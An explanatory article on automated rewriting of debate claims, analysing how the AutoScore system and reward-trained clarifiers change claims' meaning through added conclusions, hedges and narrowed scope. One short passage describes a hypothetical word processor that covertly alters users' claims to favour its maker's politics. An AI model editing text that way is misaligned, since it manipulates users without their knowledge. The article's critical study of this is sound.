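# Automated rewriting of debate claims, and how it changes what they mean

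## What a claim rewriter is asked to do, and what counts as a changed meaning

A claim is a statement in a debate that others can support or oppose. It is usually a sentence or two long, such as "Animal testing is necessary for medical development". Computational argumentation, the branch of artificial intelligence that analyses and produces arguments, works with claims. Until about 2022, researchers in the field mostly graded arguments, searched for good ones or generated new ones. In claim optimisation, a model called the rewriter instead revises an existing claim to make it read better or persuade more. The new version should still mean the same thing.

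In the doctoral thesis *Learning to Improve Arguments*, Skitalinska (2023) uses "claim" for any statement of a viewpoint, fact or line of reasoning that a person wants others to accept. In the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 model of argument, the claim is only one of six parts, and the words that give its degree of certainty ("certainly", "presumably", "probably") form a separate part, the qualifier. Skitalinska merges the parts because real arguments seldom keep them separate. A rewriter therefore receives the assertion and its qualifier in one string of text and can alter either.

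A claim also has a stance, which is its position on some proposition, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. On Kialo, the debate website that supplied the revision data for much of this work, claims are arranged in a tree, and every claim is placed under another claim that it supports or attacks.

### The task and its uses

Skitalinskaya, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2022), in *Claim Optimization in Computational Argumentation*, defined the task. The rewriter gets a claim *c*, perhaps with context such as the debate topic and the previous claim, and has to produce a claim *c̃* that meets two conditions:

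- (a) *c̃* is better than *c* in text quality, argument quality or both;
- (b) *c̃* preserves the meaning of *c* as far as possible.

Quality here includes grammar and fluency, and also whether a claim is unambiguous, relevant to the debate and understandable on its own. When a claim has several flaws, and therefore several possible rewrites, the stated goal is to find the rewrite with the highest overall quality. Condition (b) is hedged and sets no threshold, so the definition doesn't specify how much meaning a rewriter may give up for a given gain in quality.

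Claim rewriters have three main uses. A writing assistant can offer rewrites to a student or to someone posting in an online debate. A debating system can rewrite its arguments before it delivers them. Developers can also rewrite existing claims to get more training data for other models, such as stance classifiers. These uses differ in who could notice a change in meaning. A writer can compare the rewrite with their own original, while the audience of a debating system hears only the rewrite. A stance classifier is typically trained on each rewritten claim with the label somebody gave to the original, so if the rewrite has changed the stance, the label is wrong, and quite possibly nobody checks it.

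### A test for changed meaning

Condition (b) needs some account of when two sentences differ in meaning. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, offers a workable test, which is to look for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out. For example, if a rewrite changes "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent water" in a passage about a mineral inclusion, a true value of 1.49 percent fits the source but makes the rewrite false. Applying the test doesn't require knowing how much water the mineral really holds. The idea draws on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of assertion, in which asserting something narrows the possibilities that the participants in a conversation still treat as open.

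Kaliutau's search catches only rewrites that commit the author to more than the original did. A complete test also has to look for situations that the rewrite allows but the original excluded, since softening "will persist" to "may persist" changes a claim just as hardening it does. If neither search finds anything, the two versions commit their author to the same things.

| What changes | Original | Rewrite | A situation that separates them |
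|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | Refugees' slower path to employment worsens differences in crime | The same, plus "This will not increase criminality" | Crime rises after refugees arrive |
| Certainty | The effect may persist | The effect will persist | The effect fades |
| Frequency or scope | We often mistake familiarity for understanding | We always mistake familiarity for understanding | Someone, once, tells the two apart |
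| Precision | Roughly 1.5 percent water | Exactly 1.5 percent water | The true value is 1.49 percent |
| Causal force | Coffee drinkers live longer | Drinking coffee makes people live longer | Healthier people happen to drink more coffee |
| Added content | This technology could be weaponized | The same, plus "and therefore should not be allowed to exist" | The technology is dangerous but worth permitting |
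| Dropped content | Vaccinated adults can skip the test | Adults can skip the test | Unvaccinated adults have to take it |

The certainty, frequency and precision examples are Kaliutau's, and the coffee and vaccination lines are simple illustrations. The other two examples are output from Skitalinskaya and colleagues' rewriter. In the refugee example, the rewriter added opposite conclusions to the same claim depending on what else was in the input. The original claim was that childhood conditions partly explain differences in criminal activity, and that refugees' longer path to work makes matters worse. Given only this claim, the rewriter added that the result was a greater likelihood of getting involved in crime. When the input also included the previous claim in the debate, that taking in refugees will increase criminality, it added the flat denial in the table.

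Human editors also change the meaning of claims, sometimes in revisions labelled as minor corrections. In the Kialo revisions collected for *Learning From Revisions* (Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth, 2021), one editor replaced "African American soldiers" with "Black soldiers". The revision is labelled "Typo / Grammar Correction", although the new wording also includes Black soldiers who were not American. Another revision, which the claim optimisation paper gives as an example of a more neutral tone, changed a claim that Biden disagrees with liberal voters on several key issues to a claim that he lacks the support of many liberal groups because of his stance on those issues. This shifted the subject from Biden's views to how voters respond to them, and added a causal claim.

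Making a claim sound more causal matters partly because later writers copy the change. Kaliutau cites a 2014 study by Petroc Sumner and colleagues, which examined news coverage of health research that found correlations without showing causation. News stories overstated the causal claim 81% of the time when the university's press release did, and 18% of the time when it did not.

In debate, it seems right to count certainty as part of a claim's meaning, because claims that differ in certainty call for different rebuttals. An opponent can answer "X causes Y" by pointing out that the evidence is thin, but to answer "X may cause Y" they have to rule out the possibility, which is much harder. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats certainty separately from meaning. It compares "there is evidence to suggest that X may cause Y" with "we conclude that X causes Y", and holds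 that the stronger sentence loses the uncertainty while keeping the same semantic meaning. This separation makes measurement easier, since researchers can score certainty without having to settle everything else about a text.

### Cell phones and cancer

In the 2023 talk that presented the claim optimisation paper, Skitalinskaya and colleagues illustrated how people revise arguments with one claim in three versions. With the grammar tidied, they read:

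1. Cell phones cause brain cancer.
2. Cell phone radiation causes brain cancer.
3. Cell phone radiation may cause cancer.

The slide labels the move to version 2 "specification" and the move to version 3 "clarification".

Versions 2 and 3 change the claim's meaning rather than just clarifying it. If phones cause brain cancer, but through some chemical in the casing, version 1 is true and version 2 is false. Version 3 can still be true if the radiation turns out to be harmless, which version 2 excludes. Version 3 also drops the word "brain", so a possible link to skin cancer alone would be enough to make it true.

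Version 3 is arguably the best of the three. It names a mechanism that someone could investigate, and an opponent cannot refute it just by saying that the studies are inconclusive. But it gives weaker support to the parent claim, which in Skitalinska's thesis is "Radiation from cell phones and Wi-Fi is harmful." If version 2 is true, the parent claim holds for phones, whereas version 3 could be true even if the radiation harms no one. All three versions support the parent claim, so a check that looked only at whether a claim is for or against it would miss this change.

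Conditions (a) and (b) conflict when a claim's flaw is part of its meaning, and a more capable rewriter would not remove the conflict. Fixing a typo or a tangled clause doesn't change the meaning, but when a claim overstates its case, the rewriter can improve it only by changing what it commits the author to. Edits that affect content are common. Skitalinskaya and colleagues sorted 200 human revisions labeled "clarification" into finer types, with some revisions falling under more than one. They counted 58 that specified or explained something, 43 that simplified the claim and 23 that added further information, compared with 41 copy edits.

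Their instructions to human raters allowed such edits. Raters scored meaning from 1 (entirely different) to 5 (identical), but were told to accept extra information if the underlying people, events and objects stayed the same, and to be lenient toward rewrites that made a claim more general or more specific. A rater following these instructions could reasonably give version 3 a good score, even though it fails the situation test. The lenient standard is useful because a strict one would forbid most of the edits that make clarification worthwhile. However, a high meaning score under the lenient standard is weak evidence that a rewrite has kept the claim's commitments.

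Ambiguous claims are also hard to rewrite without the right context. One Kialo user wrote "Mostly the mothers, too." beneath a claim that perpetrators of child abuse are much more likely to be the child's parents. Given only the user's reply, the rewriter produced "The mothers are the most vulnerable", which turns the perpetrators into victims. Given the previous claim as well, it produced "The majority of perpetrators are the mothers, too", which is evidently what the user meant. When the added context was instead the debate topic, which was about men in childcare, it produced a sentence about mothers being responsible for childcare.

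Context does not always show which reading the author meant. Rewrites of "AGI are susceptable", from a debate on whether to create artificial general intelligence, gave three readings: susceptible to "the danger of death", to influence from humans and their biases, or to hacking. The previous claim, about an AGI turning on its creators, does not show which is right. An ambiguous sentence allows any situation that fits one of its readings, while a clear sentence allows only those that fit its single reading, so clarification in the strict sense always fails the situation test. A rewriter can at most be required to pick the author's reading, and sometimes only the author knows which that is.

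### Changes the author wants

Whether a change in meaning is a fault depends on what the author asked for, so comparing the two texts is not enough to judge it. If a writer asks for a more defensible claim, sees that the rewrite adds "may", and accepts it, the writer has changed position, which is a normal result of revising an argument. If the writer asked for a grammar check and the rewrite added the same "may" without marking the change, that is meaning drift, a change in stance, commitments or content that the author did not request.

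Showing the rewrite to the author does not always prevent a change in meaning. Skitalinska's thesis contains a mock-up of a writing tool in which a user enters "Cell phones causes brain cancer." One suggestion inserts both "radiation" and "may". The explanation beside it says the edit clarifies that phone radiation is what causes brain cancer but doesn't mention "may", so a user who relied on the explanation would accept a hedge without knowing it. The top-ranked suggestion opens with "Research shows" and adds a link, which introduces an appeal to research that the user had not made.

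Skitalinskaya and colleagues intend rewrites as suggestions, and they expect people to recognise false ones from the context. They also describe a misuse without that check, in which a word processor subtly changes its users' claims to favour the political views of the company that makes it. Those edits could be fluent and even improve the quality of the text.

### The technical ideas

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that a computer can compare texts by arithmetic. The usual comparison is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *u* and *v*,

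cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The crudest embedding just counts words. On that basis "Cell phones cause brain cancer" and "Cell phones may cause brain cancer" have a similarity of 5/√(5 × 6), or about 0.91. "Cell phones never cause brain cancer" gets the same 0.91. Modern embeddings come from neural networks that take context into account, and they can register the difference between "may" and "never". They still reduce every respect in which two texts can differ to a single number, in which one short word need not weigh much. When Skitalinskaya and colleagues cleaned the Kialo revisions, they discarded pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.8 as general changes of meaning, a filter suited to catching claims that had become something else entirely.

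One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Unlike similarity, entailment has a direction. "Cell phone radiation causes brain cancer" entails "Cell phone radiation may cause cancer", but not the reverse. Two texts that entail each other are true in exactly the same situations. In practice, a trained classifier estimates the relation, usually by labeling a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither, and it makes mistakes.

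Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. For a rewriter, each example pairs an original claim with a human editor's revision, and the model learns to produce the revision. It also learns the editors' habits, including any habit of adding a conclusion or the word "may".

Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model produces a rewrite, a scoring function assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward rewrites more likely. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Clarify?*, propose a method of this kind that aims to balance content preservation with clarity. A simple reward with the same aim would be

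*r* = *w* × preservation + (1 − *w*) × clarity,

with *w* between 0 and 1. The trade-off that condition (b) leaves vague now has an exact price. At *w* = 0.5, a rewrite that loses 0.1 in preservation and gains 0.2 in clarity beats one that changes nothing.

Models trained on a reward can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and train on

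*r* − *β* log( *p*<sub>new</sub>(*y* | *x*) / *p*<sub>start</sub>(*y* | *x*) ).

Here *x* is the original claim, *y* is the rewrite, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. The two probabilities are those that the model in training and a frozen copy of the starting model give to *y*. Averaged over the rewrites of the model in training, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty therefore measures the distance between the two models, not between a rewrite and the original claim. If the starting model already tends to turn "may" into "will", the penalty does nothing to discourage it.

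## Generating several rewrites and choosing the best one

Skitalinskaya and colleagues built the first claim optimisation system in 2022 and published it at a language generation conference in 2023. Its language model is tiny by 2026 standards, but the system is unusually easy to inspect because the researchers released the training data and reported the weight of each score used to choose among the rewrites. The weights add up to 1, and the weight for preserving meaning was 0.01.

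The system uses a fine-tuned model to write ten versions of a claim, then a formula to score them and pick one. Both stages depend on the record of edits on Kialo.

### The revision histories

On the debate site Kialo, any user can suggest an edit to any claim, and the debate's moderators accept or reject it. The site keeps each version. Skitalinskaya and colleagues built a corpus called ClaimRev from all 1,628 debates on the site in June 2020. It holds the revision histories of 124,312 claims. Each edit gives a pair of texts, the claim before and the claim after, for a total of 210,222 pairs, or about 1.7 per claim.

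In the corpus, the later version in each pair counts as the better one. To check this, two of the researchers read 315 pairs and judged how each edit had affected the claim's quality. They found that 292 edits (93%) improved the claim, 8 made no difference and 6 made it worse, and they disagreed about the rest. This is decent evidence that a model can learn about quality from the corpus. But they didn't check whether the edits preserved the claim's meaning, and Kialo's procedure doesn't guarantee that. Someone other than the original writer can edit a claim, and a moderator can approve a version that the writer never meant.

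Moderators can give the reason for an edit in a free text field. They used 8,105 different labels, but three of them account for 92% of the labelled pairs.

| Label | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Claim clarification | 63,729 |
| Typo or grammar correction | 59,690 |
| Corrected or added links | 17,882 |
| Changed meaning of claim | 1,178 |
| Miscellaneous | 10,464 |
| No label | 57,279 |

For the rewriter, Skitalinskaya and colleagues kept only pairs with one of the three main labels, which left 198,089. They dropped pairs that editors had marked as changing the meaning, which makes sense for a model meant to preserve it. But this filter relies on the labels, and more than a quarter of the pairs had none (27% in the table, 26% according to the researchers). They therefore trained a classifier to guess the missing labels. It was based on BERT, a language model from 2018, and chose from six labels,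 including one for changes of meaning.

Editors had given the three main labels to 141,301 pairs, so the classifier must have labelled the other 56,788, or 29% of the final dataset. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81 out of 1. The score is an average weighted by class size, and changes of meaning make up less than 1% of the labelled pairs, so a classifier could miss all of them and lose only about 0.01. The score therefore doesn't show how well the classifier detects changes of meaning, the class that matters most here. If the researchers also dropped all the miscellaneous pairs, the classifier can have screened out only about 500 of the 57,279 unlabelled pairs.

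The labels that people wrote can also be incomplete. Skitalinskaya and Wachsmuth (2023) point out in *To Revise or Not to Revise* that editors often make several kinds of change in one revision, such as fixing the grammar and making the claim more specific, but the label records only one. If an editor corrected a spelling mistake and deleted a "may" in the same edit, the pair could enter the training data as a typo correction. They also describe revision data as noisy and biased, since users disagree about what needs editing. They excluded histories in which someone had restored an earlier version from their own study, in case these were edit wars.

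The filter for low similarity had already removed the most drastic changes from ClaimRev, mostly made by users reorganising a debate. The remaining pairs had few large changes of meaning and an unknown number of small ones. The researchers set aside 600 pairs for testing, 200 with each main label, and divided the rest between training (90%) and validation (10%).

### Ten candidates and three scores

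BART, a model with 400 million parameters, writes the candidates. It reads a whole text and then writes another. Fine-tuning it on the Kialo pairs took about two hours on two gaming graphics cards.

BART generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Always taking the most probable one gives a single output, which Skitalinskaya and colleagues call Top-1. In 31% of the test cases, Top-1 was identical to the original claim. To get more variety, the researchers also sampled at random from the 5 most probable tokens at each step, then from the 10 most probable, and so on until they had ten candidates.

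Each candidate then gets three scores:

- **Fluency.** A BERT classifier estimates the probability that the text is fluent. The researchers trained it on shortened sentences that three to five people had rated, and counted a sentence as fluent only if all of them gave it the top mark. It is right 77.4% of the time.
- **Meaning.** This is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the candidate and the original claim. The embeddings come from Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT adapted for comparing sentences.
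- **Argument quality.** Another BERT classifier compares the candidate with the original and estimates the probability that the candidate is better. It learned from the ClaimRev pairs and is right 75.5% of the time.

The total, called AutoScore, is a weighted sum of the three after normalisation:

AutoScore = *α* · fluency + *β* · meaning + *γ* · argument, with *α* + *β* + *γ* = 1.

The candidate with the highest total becomes the system's output.

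In this formula, a high "argument quality" score means only that a text looks like the result of a Kialo edit, because the classifier was trained to tell which of two versions came later on Kialo. Length is one sign of a later version. In the experiments that introduced ClaimRev, Skitalinskaya and colleagues found that picking the longer version gave the right answer about 61% of the time. Their best classifier reached 89% accuracy on link edits and 84% on typo corrections, but only 57% on the few pairs that editors had labelled as changes of meaning, where guessing would give 50%.

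### Why meaning got a weight of 0.01

Skitalinskaya and colleagues chose the weights by trying combinations in steps of 0.01, with each weight between 0.01 and 0.98. They kept the combination for which AutoScore correlated best with the order of versions in the validation histories. That combination was *α* = 0.43 for fluency, *β* = 0.01 for meaning, the lowest value the search allowed, and *γ* = 0.56 for argument quality.

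Suppose one candidate's normalised similarity is 0.50 lower than another's, which is a huge difference. This lowers its score by 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005 points. An advantage of 0.005 / 0.56, or about 0.009, in argument quality makes up for it, as does one of about 0.012 in fluency. The argument quality score comes from a classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time, so a difference of 0.009 carries almost no information.

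In their conference talk, Skitalinskaya and colleagues illustrated the formula with three made-up candidates. The last column shows what the totals would be if all three scores counted equally.

| Candidate | Fluency | Meaning | Argument quality | AutoScore | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

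Candidate 2 ranks first under both AutoScore and equal weights. Under AutoScore, the candidate furthest from the original claim comes second, well ahead of the closest one. With equal weights, those two swap places.

The low weight follows from what the researchers asked the search to predict. Later versions of a claim can only stay the same as the first version or move away from it, so high similarity is, if anything, a sign of an early version, which the method counts as worse. The validation data also contained hardly any examples from which the search could learn to penalise a change of meaning, because the researchers had removed the pairs with low similarity and the pairs labelled as meaning changes. Edits that moderators rejected for distorting a claim presumably never became versions either. When moderators accepted an edit that changed the meaning, its later position still marked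 it as an improvement.

Skitalinskaya and colleagues offer a different explanation. They suppose that the generated candidates are generally similar to the original, so their meaning is unlikely to differ much, and they suggest that the meaning score could perhaps be left out. This can't explain the fitted weight, because the search used human revisions, not the generated candidates.

Nor would similar texts lead to a low weight in themselves. If the three scores were uncorrelated with one another, the weights that maximise the correlation would be proportional to

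*ρ*<sub>i</sub> / *σ*<sub>i</sub>,

where *ρ*<sub>i</sub> is the correlation of score *i* with the order of the versions and *σ*<sub>i</sub> is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the score varies. Halving the variation doubles the weight. So a score that varies little but still predicts the order should get a large weight, and a weight at the minimum suggests a correlation close to zero or below it. In reality the scores are probably correlated to some degree, which makes this a rough guide.

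The researchers' point could still be used to defend the weight, wherever it came from. If all ten candidates mean nearly the same as the original, ignoring meaning does little harm.

### The results

Human annotators judged that the system improved 60% of the 600 test claims, made 16% worse and left the quality of the other 24% about the same. Skitalinskaya and colleagues also compared AutoScore with other ways of choosing among the ten candidates. These included Top-1, random choice and SVMRank, a ranking method they trained on the ClaimRev revisions. Five crowdworkers rated each text, and five ranked the four choices for each claim.

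The table shows the automatic scores beside the human ratings. The human ratings come from the published version, as reprinted in Skitalinska's thesis. A lower mean rank is better.

| Method | Left unchanged | Similarity to original | Argument quality, classifier (0–1) | Argument quality, human (1–5) | Meaning, human (1–5) | Mean rank (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 31% | 0.97 | 0.65 | 3.61 | 3.65 | 2.16 |
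| Random | 28% | 0.97 | 0.68 | 3.50 | 3.53 | 2.06 |
| SVMRank | 3% | 0.94 | 0.76 | 3.69 | 3.66 | 1.95 |
| AutoScore | 2% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 3.61 | 3.57 | 1.92 |
| Human editors | – | 0.94 | 0.74 | – | – | – |

AutoScore has the best mean rank. Its lead is statistically significant over Top-1 and the random choice, but slight over SVMRank. The crowdworkers agreed only weakly about the ranking, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers note that such values are common for subjective tasks.

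Choosing by AutoScore instead of taking Top-1 raised the classifier's average score for argument quality from 0.65 to 0.86, but the human rating was 3.61 in both cases. The system even scores higher than the human editors whose revisions were used to train the classifier. That probably reflects the classifier's mistakes rather than better arguments, because AutoScore uses the same classifier to choose among ten candidates, and so favors candidates the classifier overrates as well as good ones. AutoScore does have the advantages that it seldom returns the claim unchanged and that its choices got slightly higher fluency ratings than Top-1 (2.33 against 2.29 out of 3).

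AutoScore also does better than Top-1 when the rewrites are compared automatically with human revisions. The comparison uses SARI, which measures how well the words that a rewrite adds, keeps and deletes match an editor's choices. AutoScore scores 43.7, Top-1 scores 39.7, and leaving every claim unchanged scores 27.9. But choosing by argument quality alone, without AutoScore's other two scores, does almost as well, at 43.6. AutoScore also had a higher SARI score than Top-1 when the researchers applied the method to how-to instructions and to formal texts such as news and scientific papers. They did not collect human ratings for these texts, so the results don't directly show whether the rewrites kept the original meaning.

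The raters gave AutoScore's choices 3.57 out of 5 for preserving meaning and Top-1's 3.65. An earlier version of the paper reports 3.65 and 3.73, the same gap of 0.08. On the raters' scale, 3 means moderate differences and 4 means minor ones. Their instructions were lenient, so a stricter reading would have produced lower scores. Skitalinska views AutoScore's lower score positively, as a reflection of the more diverse changes that raters preferred.

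A gap of 0.08 is weak evidence, because the ratings seem to be very noisy. Top-1 returned the original claim in 31% of cases. If raters had given all of those a 5 for "identical", the claims that Top-1 did edit would need an average of only about 3.0 to produce the overall 3.65. The same calculation for AutoScore gives about 3.5. Top-1's edits would then have distorted claims much more than AutoScore's, although both sets of edits are about equally far from the originals when measured with embeddings. More likely, raters often gave identical sentences less than a 5. The researchers corrected for careless raters with a statistical model that estimates each person's reliability, but only 39% of the 46 crowdworkers scored above 0.3 on its scale from 0 to 1.

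### Are the candidates all close to the original?

The rewrites stay close to the original claims, as measured by embedding similarity. AutoScore's choices have an average similarity of 0.95 to the originals, about the same as human revisions (0.94), and randomly chosen candidates average 0.97. For comparison, the average similarity between a rewritten claim and the claim above it in the debate is 0.55.

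A larger weight on similarity would not have helped much. With the three scores weighted equally, AutoScore's choices average 0.88 and Top-1's average 0.78, because AutoScore loses only 0.02 in similarity and gains much more on the other two scores. When Skitalinskaya and colleagues chose candidates by similarity alone, they got the original claim back unchanged in 72% of cases. This is to be expected, since similarity is highest when nothing changes. The score penalises useful corrections as well as harmful changes, and there is no reason to think that some weight between 0.01 and 1 would separate the two.

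A candidate can be close to the original in this sense and still make a different claim. Several of the AutoScore choices that the researchers print fail the situation test. One original claim is that scientists found a global ocean under the ice of Saturn's moon Enceladus. The system added that this suggests the moon may hold life, while the human editor added nothing. Another is that many games try to depict the norms and attitudes of the real world. The system added that they do this to give players a better understanding of the world. A developer who copies real attitudes just to sell more games would fit the original but not the rewrite.

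The worst example starts from a fragment, "Easy to cheat, and procastinate". AutoScore chose "The UBI is easy to cheat and easy to manipulate", which is about universal basic income, while the human revision is about flexible schedules. The system changed the subject of the claim, the kind of strong deviation that the researchers thought unlikely. Top-1 only added "It is" to the fragment.

Not every choice is like this. For a claim about progress in twentieth-century Europe, AutoScore chose a candidate that added only a comma, whereas Top-1 added a conclusion about how the world had changed in the last 150 years. These selected examples can't show how often the system goes wrong, but they do show that a low weight on meaning can matter even when the generator is good.

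The defence is weaker when the generator is worse. For comparison, Skitalinskaya and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to write the candidates. Its Top-1 outputs had an average similarity to the original of only 0.68. Choosing by AutoScore raised fluency from 0.27 to 0.52 and argument quality from 0.31 to 0.53, but similarity fell further, to 0.65. The formula does not prevent such a fall. It depends on the generator staying close to the original, so anyone who uses a different generator has to check that again.

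### Eight types of edit

Two of the researchers sorted the system's 600 outputs and the 600 human revisions of the same claims into eight types, to see how the system was changing claims. A revision can belong to more than one type. For the human revisions, the two researchers disagreed on only 29 cases, which they then resolved together. The last two columns show how often annotators judged the system's rewrites better or worse than the original.

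| Type | What the edit does | Human | System | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Spells out a fact or a meaning, for instance with an example | 59 | 152 | 65% | 16% |
| Elaboration | Adds a fact or other new information | 23 | 55 | 62% | 20% |
| Simplification | Cuts information or untangles the sentence | 43 | 18 | 61% | 11% |
| Reframing | Puts the claim in other words | 29 | 21 | 62% | 5% |
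| Corroboration | Adds, changes or removes links to evidence | 161 | 38 | 53% | 24% |
| Neutralisation | Makes the tone more neutral | 7 | 0 | – | – |
| Disambiguation | Replaces unclear pronouns, acronyms and the like | 8 | 8 | 63% | 12% |
| Copy editing | Corrects grammar, spelling, tone or punctuation | 293 | 301 | 59% | 15% |

About half of the system's edits are copy editing, which by definition doesn't change the main point. The other half are of types that can change what the author is committed to. The system made claims more specific 152 times, compared with 59 for human editors, and elaborated on them 55 times, compared with 23. It rarely cut anything, making between eleven and twelve such additions for every simplification, while the human editors made about two.

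Part of this gap comes from how the researchers built the test set. Link edits make up a third of its human revisions but only about 13% of the pairs with a main label in ClaimRev, and people who add a link seldom elaborate on the claim at the same time. If the human revisions had the same mix of labels as ClaimRev, roughly 80 of the 600 would be specifications and 31 would be elaborations. The system would still add detail nearly twice as often as people do.

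The selection stage is a likely cause of the rest. The argument quality score has the largest weight, and it comes from data in which the longer version is usually the better one. In the examples about Enceladus and games, Top-1 left the claim unchanged, but AutoScore chose a version with an extra clause over the unchanged one. The same tendency appears in the researchers' diagram of the system, which uses the claim that gene editing technology "could be weaponized". One candidate only added a placeholder for a link, and another added that it was important to guard against this. AutoScore chose a third, which added a link and concluded that the technology should not be allowed to exist, a much bigger change than either of the others.

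Skitalinskaya and colleagues noticed that Kialo revisions often have a statement followed by a conclusion, and that the generator frequently copied this pattern. The second sentence sometimes just restated the claim and sometimes drew a fallacious conclusion that contradicted it.

Spelling out a claim tends to narrow it, as it did with the cell phone claim. This applies even to specification, which sounds safer than elaboration because the researchers define it as explaining a claim without adding new information. In one of the system's rewrites of the weaponization claim, criminals could use the technology to create and weaponize "bio-mechanisms". If only government scientists can do that, the original claim is true but the rewrite is false. A reader may well prefer the rewrite anyway because it is more concrete.

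The additions are also more likely than some other edits to make a claim worse. Elaboration did so in 20% of cases and corroboration in 24%, the highest rates of any type, as Skitalinskaya and colleagues pointed out in their talk. The rate for reframing was 5%, but that is only one claim out of 21. The corroboration outputs in the paper also have a placeholder where the source's address should be, but a reader who sees a link will assume that somebody has found evidence for the claim.

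### Giving the system more context

A claim of five or six words gives a rewriter little information to draw on when adding detail. Skitalinskaya and colleagues therefore trained versions of the generator that also received the debate topic or the previous claim as input. Two of the researchers then compared 600 rewrites made with the previous claim against 600 made without it. Including the previous claim improved overall quality in 12% of cases and lowered it in 1%, and in 36% it produced a rewrite that was better grounded in the debate. It also led to fewer wrong specifications, especially for claims of up to ten words, and fewer unsound conclusions.

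This simple change brings solid gains and addresses one cause of meaning drift, the lack of information about what an author is talking about. But the extra text can also make a rewrite drift from the claim. One Kialo user wrote that Jeremy Hunt was the candidate best placed to unify the British Parliament and get a Brexit deal passed. The previous claim was only his name. With that as context, the system wrote that Hunt could use his position as prime minister to unify Parliament. The rewrite drops the comparison with his rivals, so it could be true even if all of them could do it better.

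In another debate, a claim criticised the high penalties for people who miss their payments under a health insurance scheme in Indiana. When the system rewrote the claim with the debate topic as context (whether Trump or Biden would make a better president), it added that the penalties "were imposed in 2015", though neither the claim nor the topic gives a date. Over the whole test set, the rewrites' average similarity in meaning to the originals was 0.95 whether the system had the previous claim, the topic or no context, so this score did not reflect the differences that the researchers found by reading.

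Skitalinskaya and colleagues suggested that future systems could learn to generate and select rewrites together, instead of filtering the output of an already trained generator. Wang and colleagues later came closer to this with their reward-trained rewriter.

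## Training a rewriter with rewards

The first claim optimisation system used its quality scores only to choose among ten finished rewrites. Reward training uses such scores to change the model that produces the rewrites. This can take many trial rewrites, such as the 3.2 million used for a 2024 system. Mistakes in the scoring function matter more in reward training, because the model can learn to produce overrated rewrites for any claim it gets. A selection formula can pick an overrated rewrite only if one is among the ten.

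### Rewarding clarity

Wang and colleagues trained three chat models with about seven billion parameters each (Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2) to clarify claims. They used 21,237 pairs from the Kialo revisions, each made up of a claim's last version and the one before it, where the final edit was a clarification. Their reward for turning an original claim *x* into a rewrite *y* is

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *α* · clarity gain + (1 − *α*) · similarity, with *α* = 0.5.

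Similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the two texts. The clarity gain is a classifier's estimate of how likely *y* is to be a clarified version, minus its estimate for *x*. Wang and colleagues also reduce the reward by the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Meaning counts for far more in this reward than in the selection formula, where its weight was 0.01. But with equal weights, a rewrite still scores higher than the unchanged claim whenever it gains more in clarity than it loses in similarity.

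That might be a fair exchange if the clarity score, which makes up half of the reward, were reliable, but it is very noisy. The classifier that produces it was trained on equal numbers of clarified and unclarified claims, and its F1 score is only 0.601. On a test set with the same balance, a coin toss would score about 0.5. The paper doesn't specify whether the 0.601 is for the "clarified" class alone. If it is, calling every claim clarified would score higher, at 0.667.

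The table compares prompting alone, supervised fine-tuning on the human revisions, and reward training. The last column shows how often ChatGPT-3.5 preferred the model's version to the human revision.

| Model | Method | Clarity | Similarity to human revision | Preferred to human revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Prompt only | 0.581 | 0.696 | 74% |
| | Supervised | 0.732 | 0.752 | 85% |
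| | Reward | 0.759 | 0.711 | 85% |
| Mistral | Prompt only | 0.583 | 0.711 | 80% |
| | Supervised | 0.683 | 0.744 | 83% |
| | Reward | 0.750 | 0.713 | 86% |
| Qwen2 | Prompt only | 0.565 | 0.683 | 75% |
| | Supervised | 0.704 | 0.700 | 85% |
| | Reward | 0.722 | 0.696 | 85% |

For Llama 2, moving from supervised to reward training raised clarity from 0.732 to 0.759 and lowered similarity from 0.752 to 0.711. The other two models showed the same pattern, though the changes were slight for Qwen2. The classifier that supplied the reward also scored clarity, so the clarity gains mainly confirm that training increased the reward.

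The similarity column compares the model's rewrite with the human revision, and none of the paper's evaluation measures compares the rewrite with the original claim. The drop of 0.041 could reflect a change in meaning, or the model may just have worded things differently from the editor. Wang and colleagues suggest that many test claims needed only a few changed words and that the reward-trained model changed more than the editors had. This is plausible, but a model that edits more than necessary also has more chances to change the claim's meaning.

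According to the paper, reward training started from the prompted model rather than the fine-tuned one, so the two methods are alternatives. The paper also reports using 21,237 pairs for supervised training, which is the whole dataset, including the tenth set aside for testing. If that figure isn't a mistake, the supervised scores are probably too high.

ChatGPT's verdicts don't settle the matter either, because it saw the rewrite and the human revision but not the original claim. It was asked which of the two was clearer and more accurate, without ambiguity or vagueness, but it could judge only how accurate the wording seemed. It could easily have preferred a precise statement of something the author never claimed.

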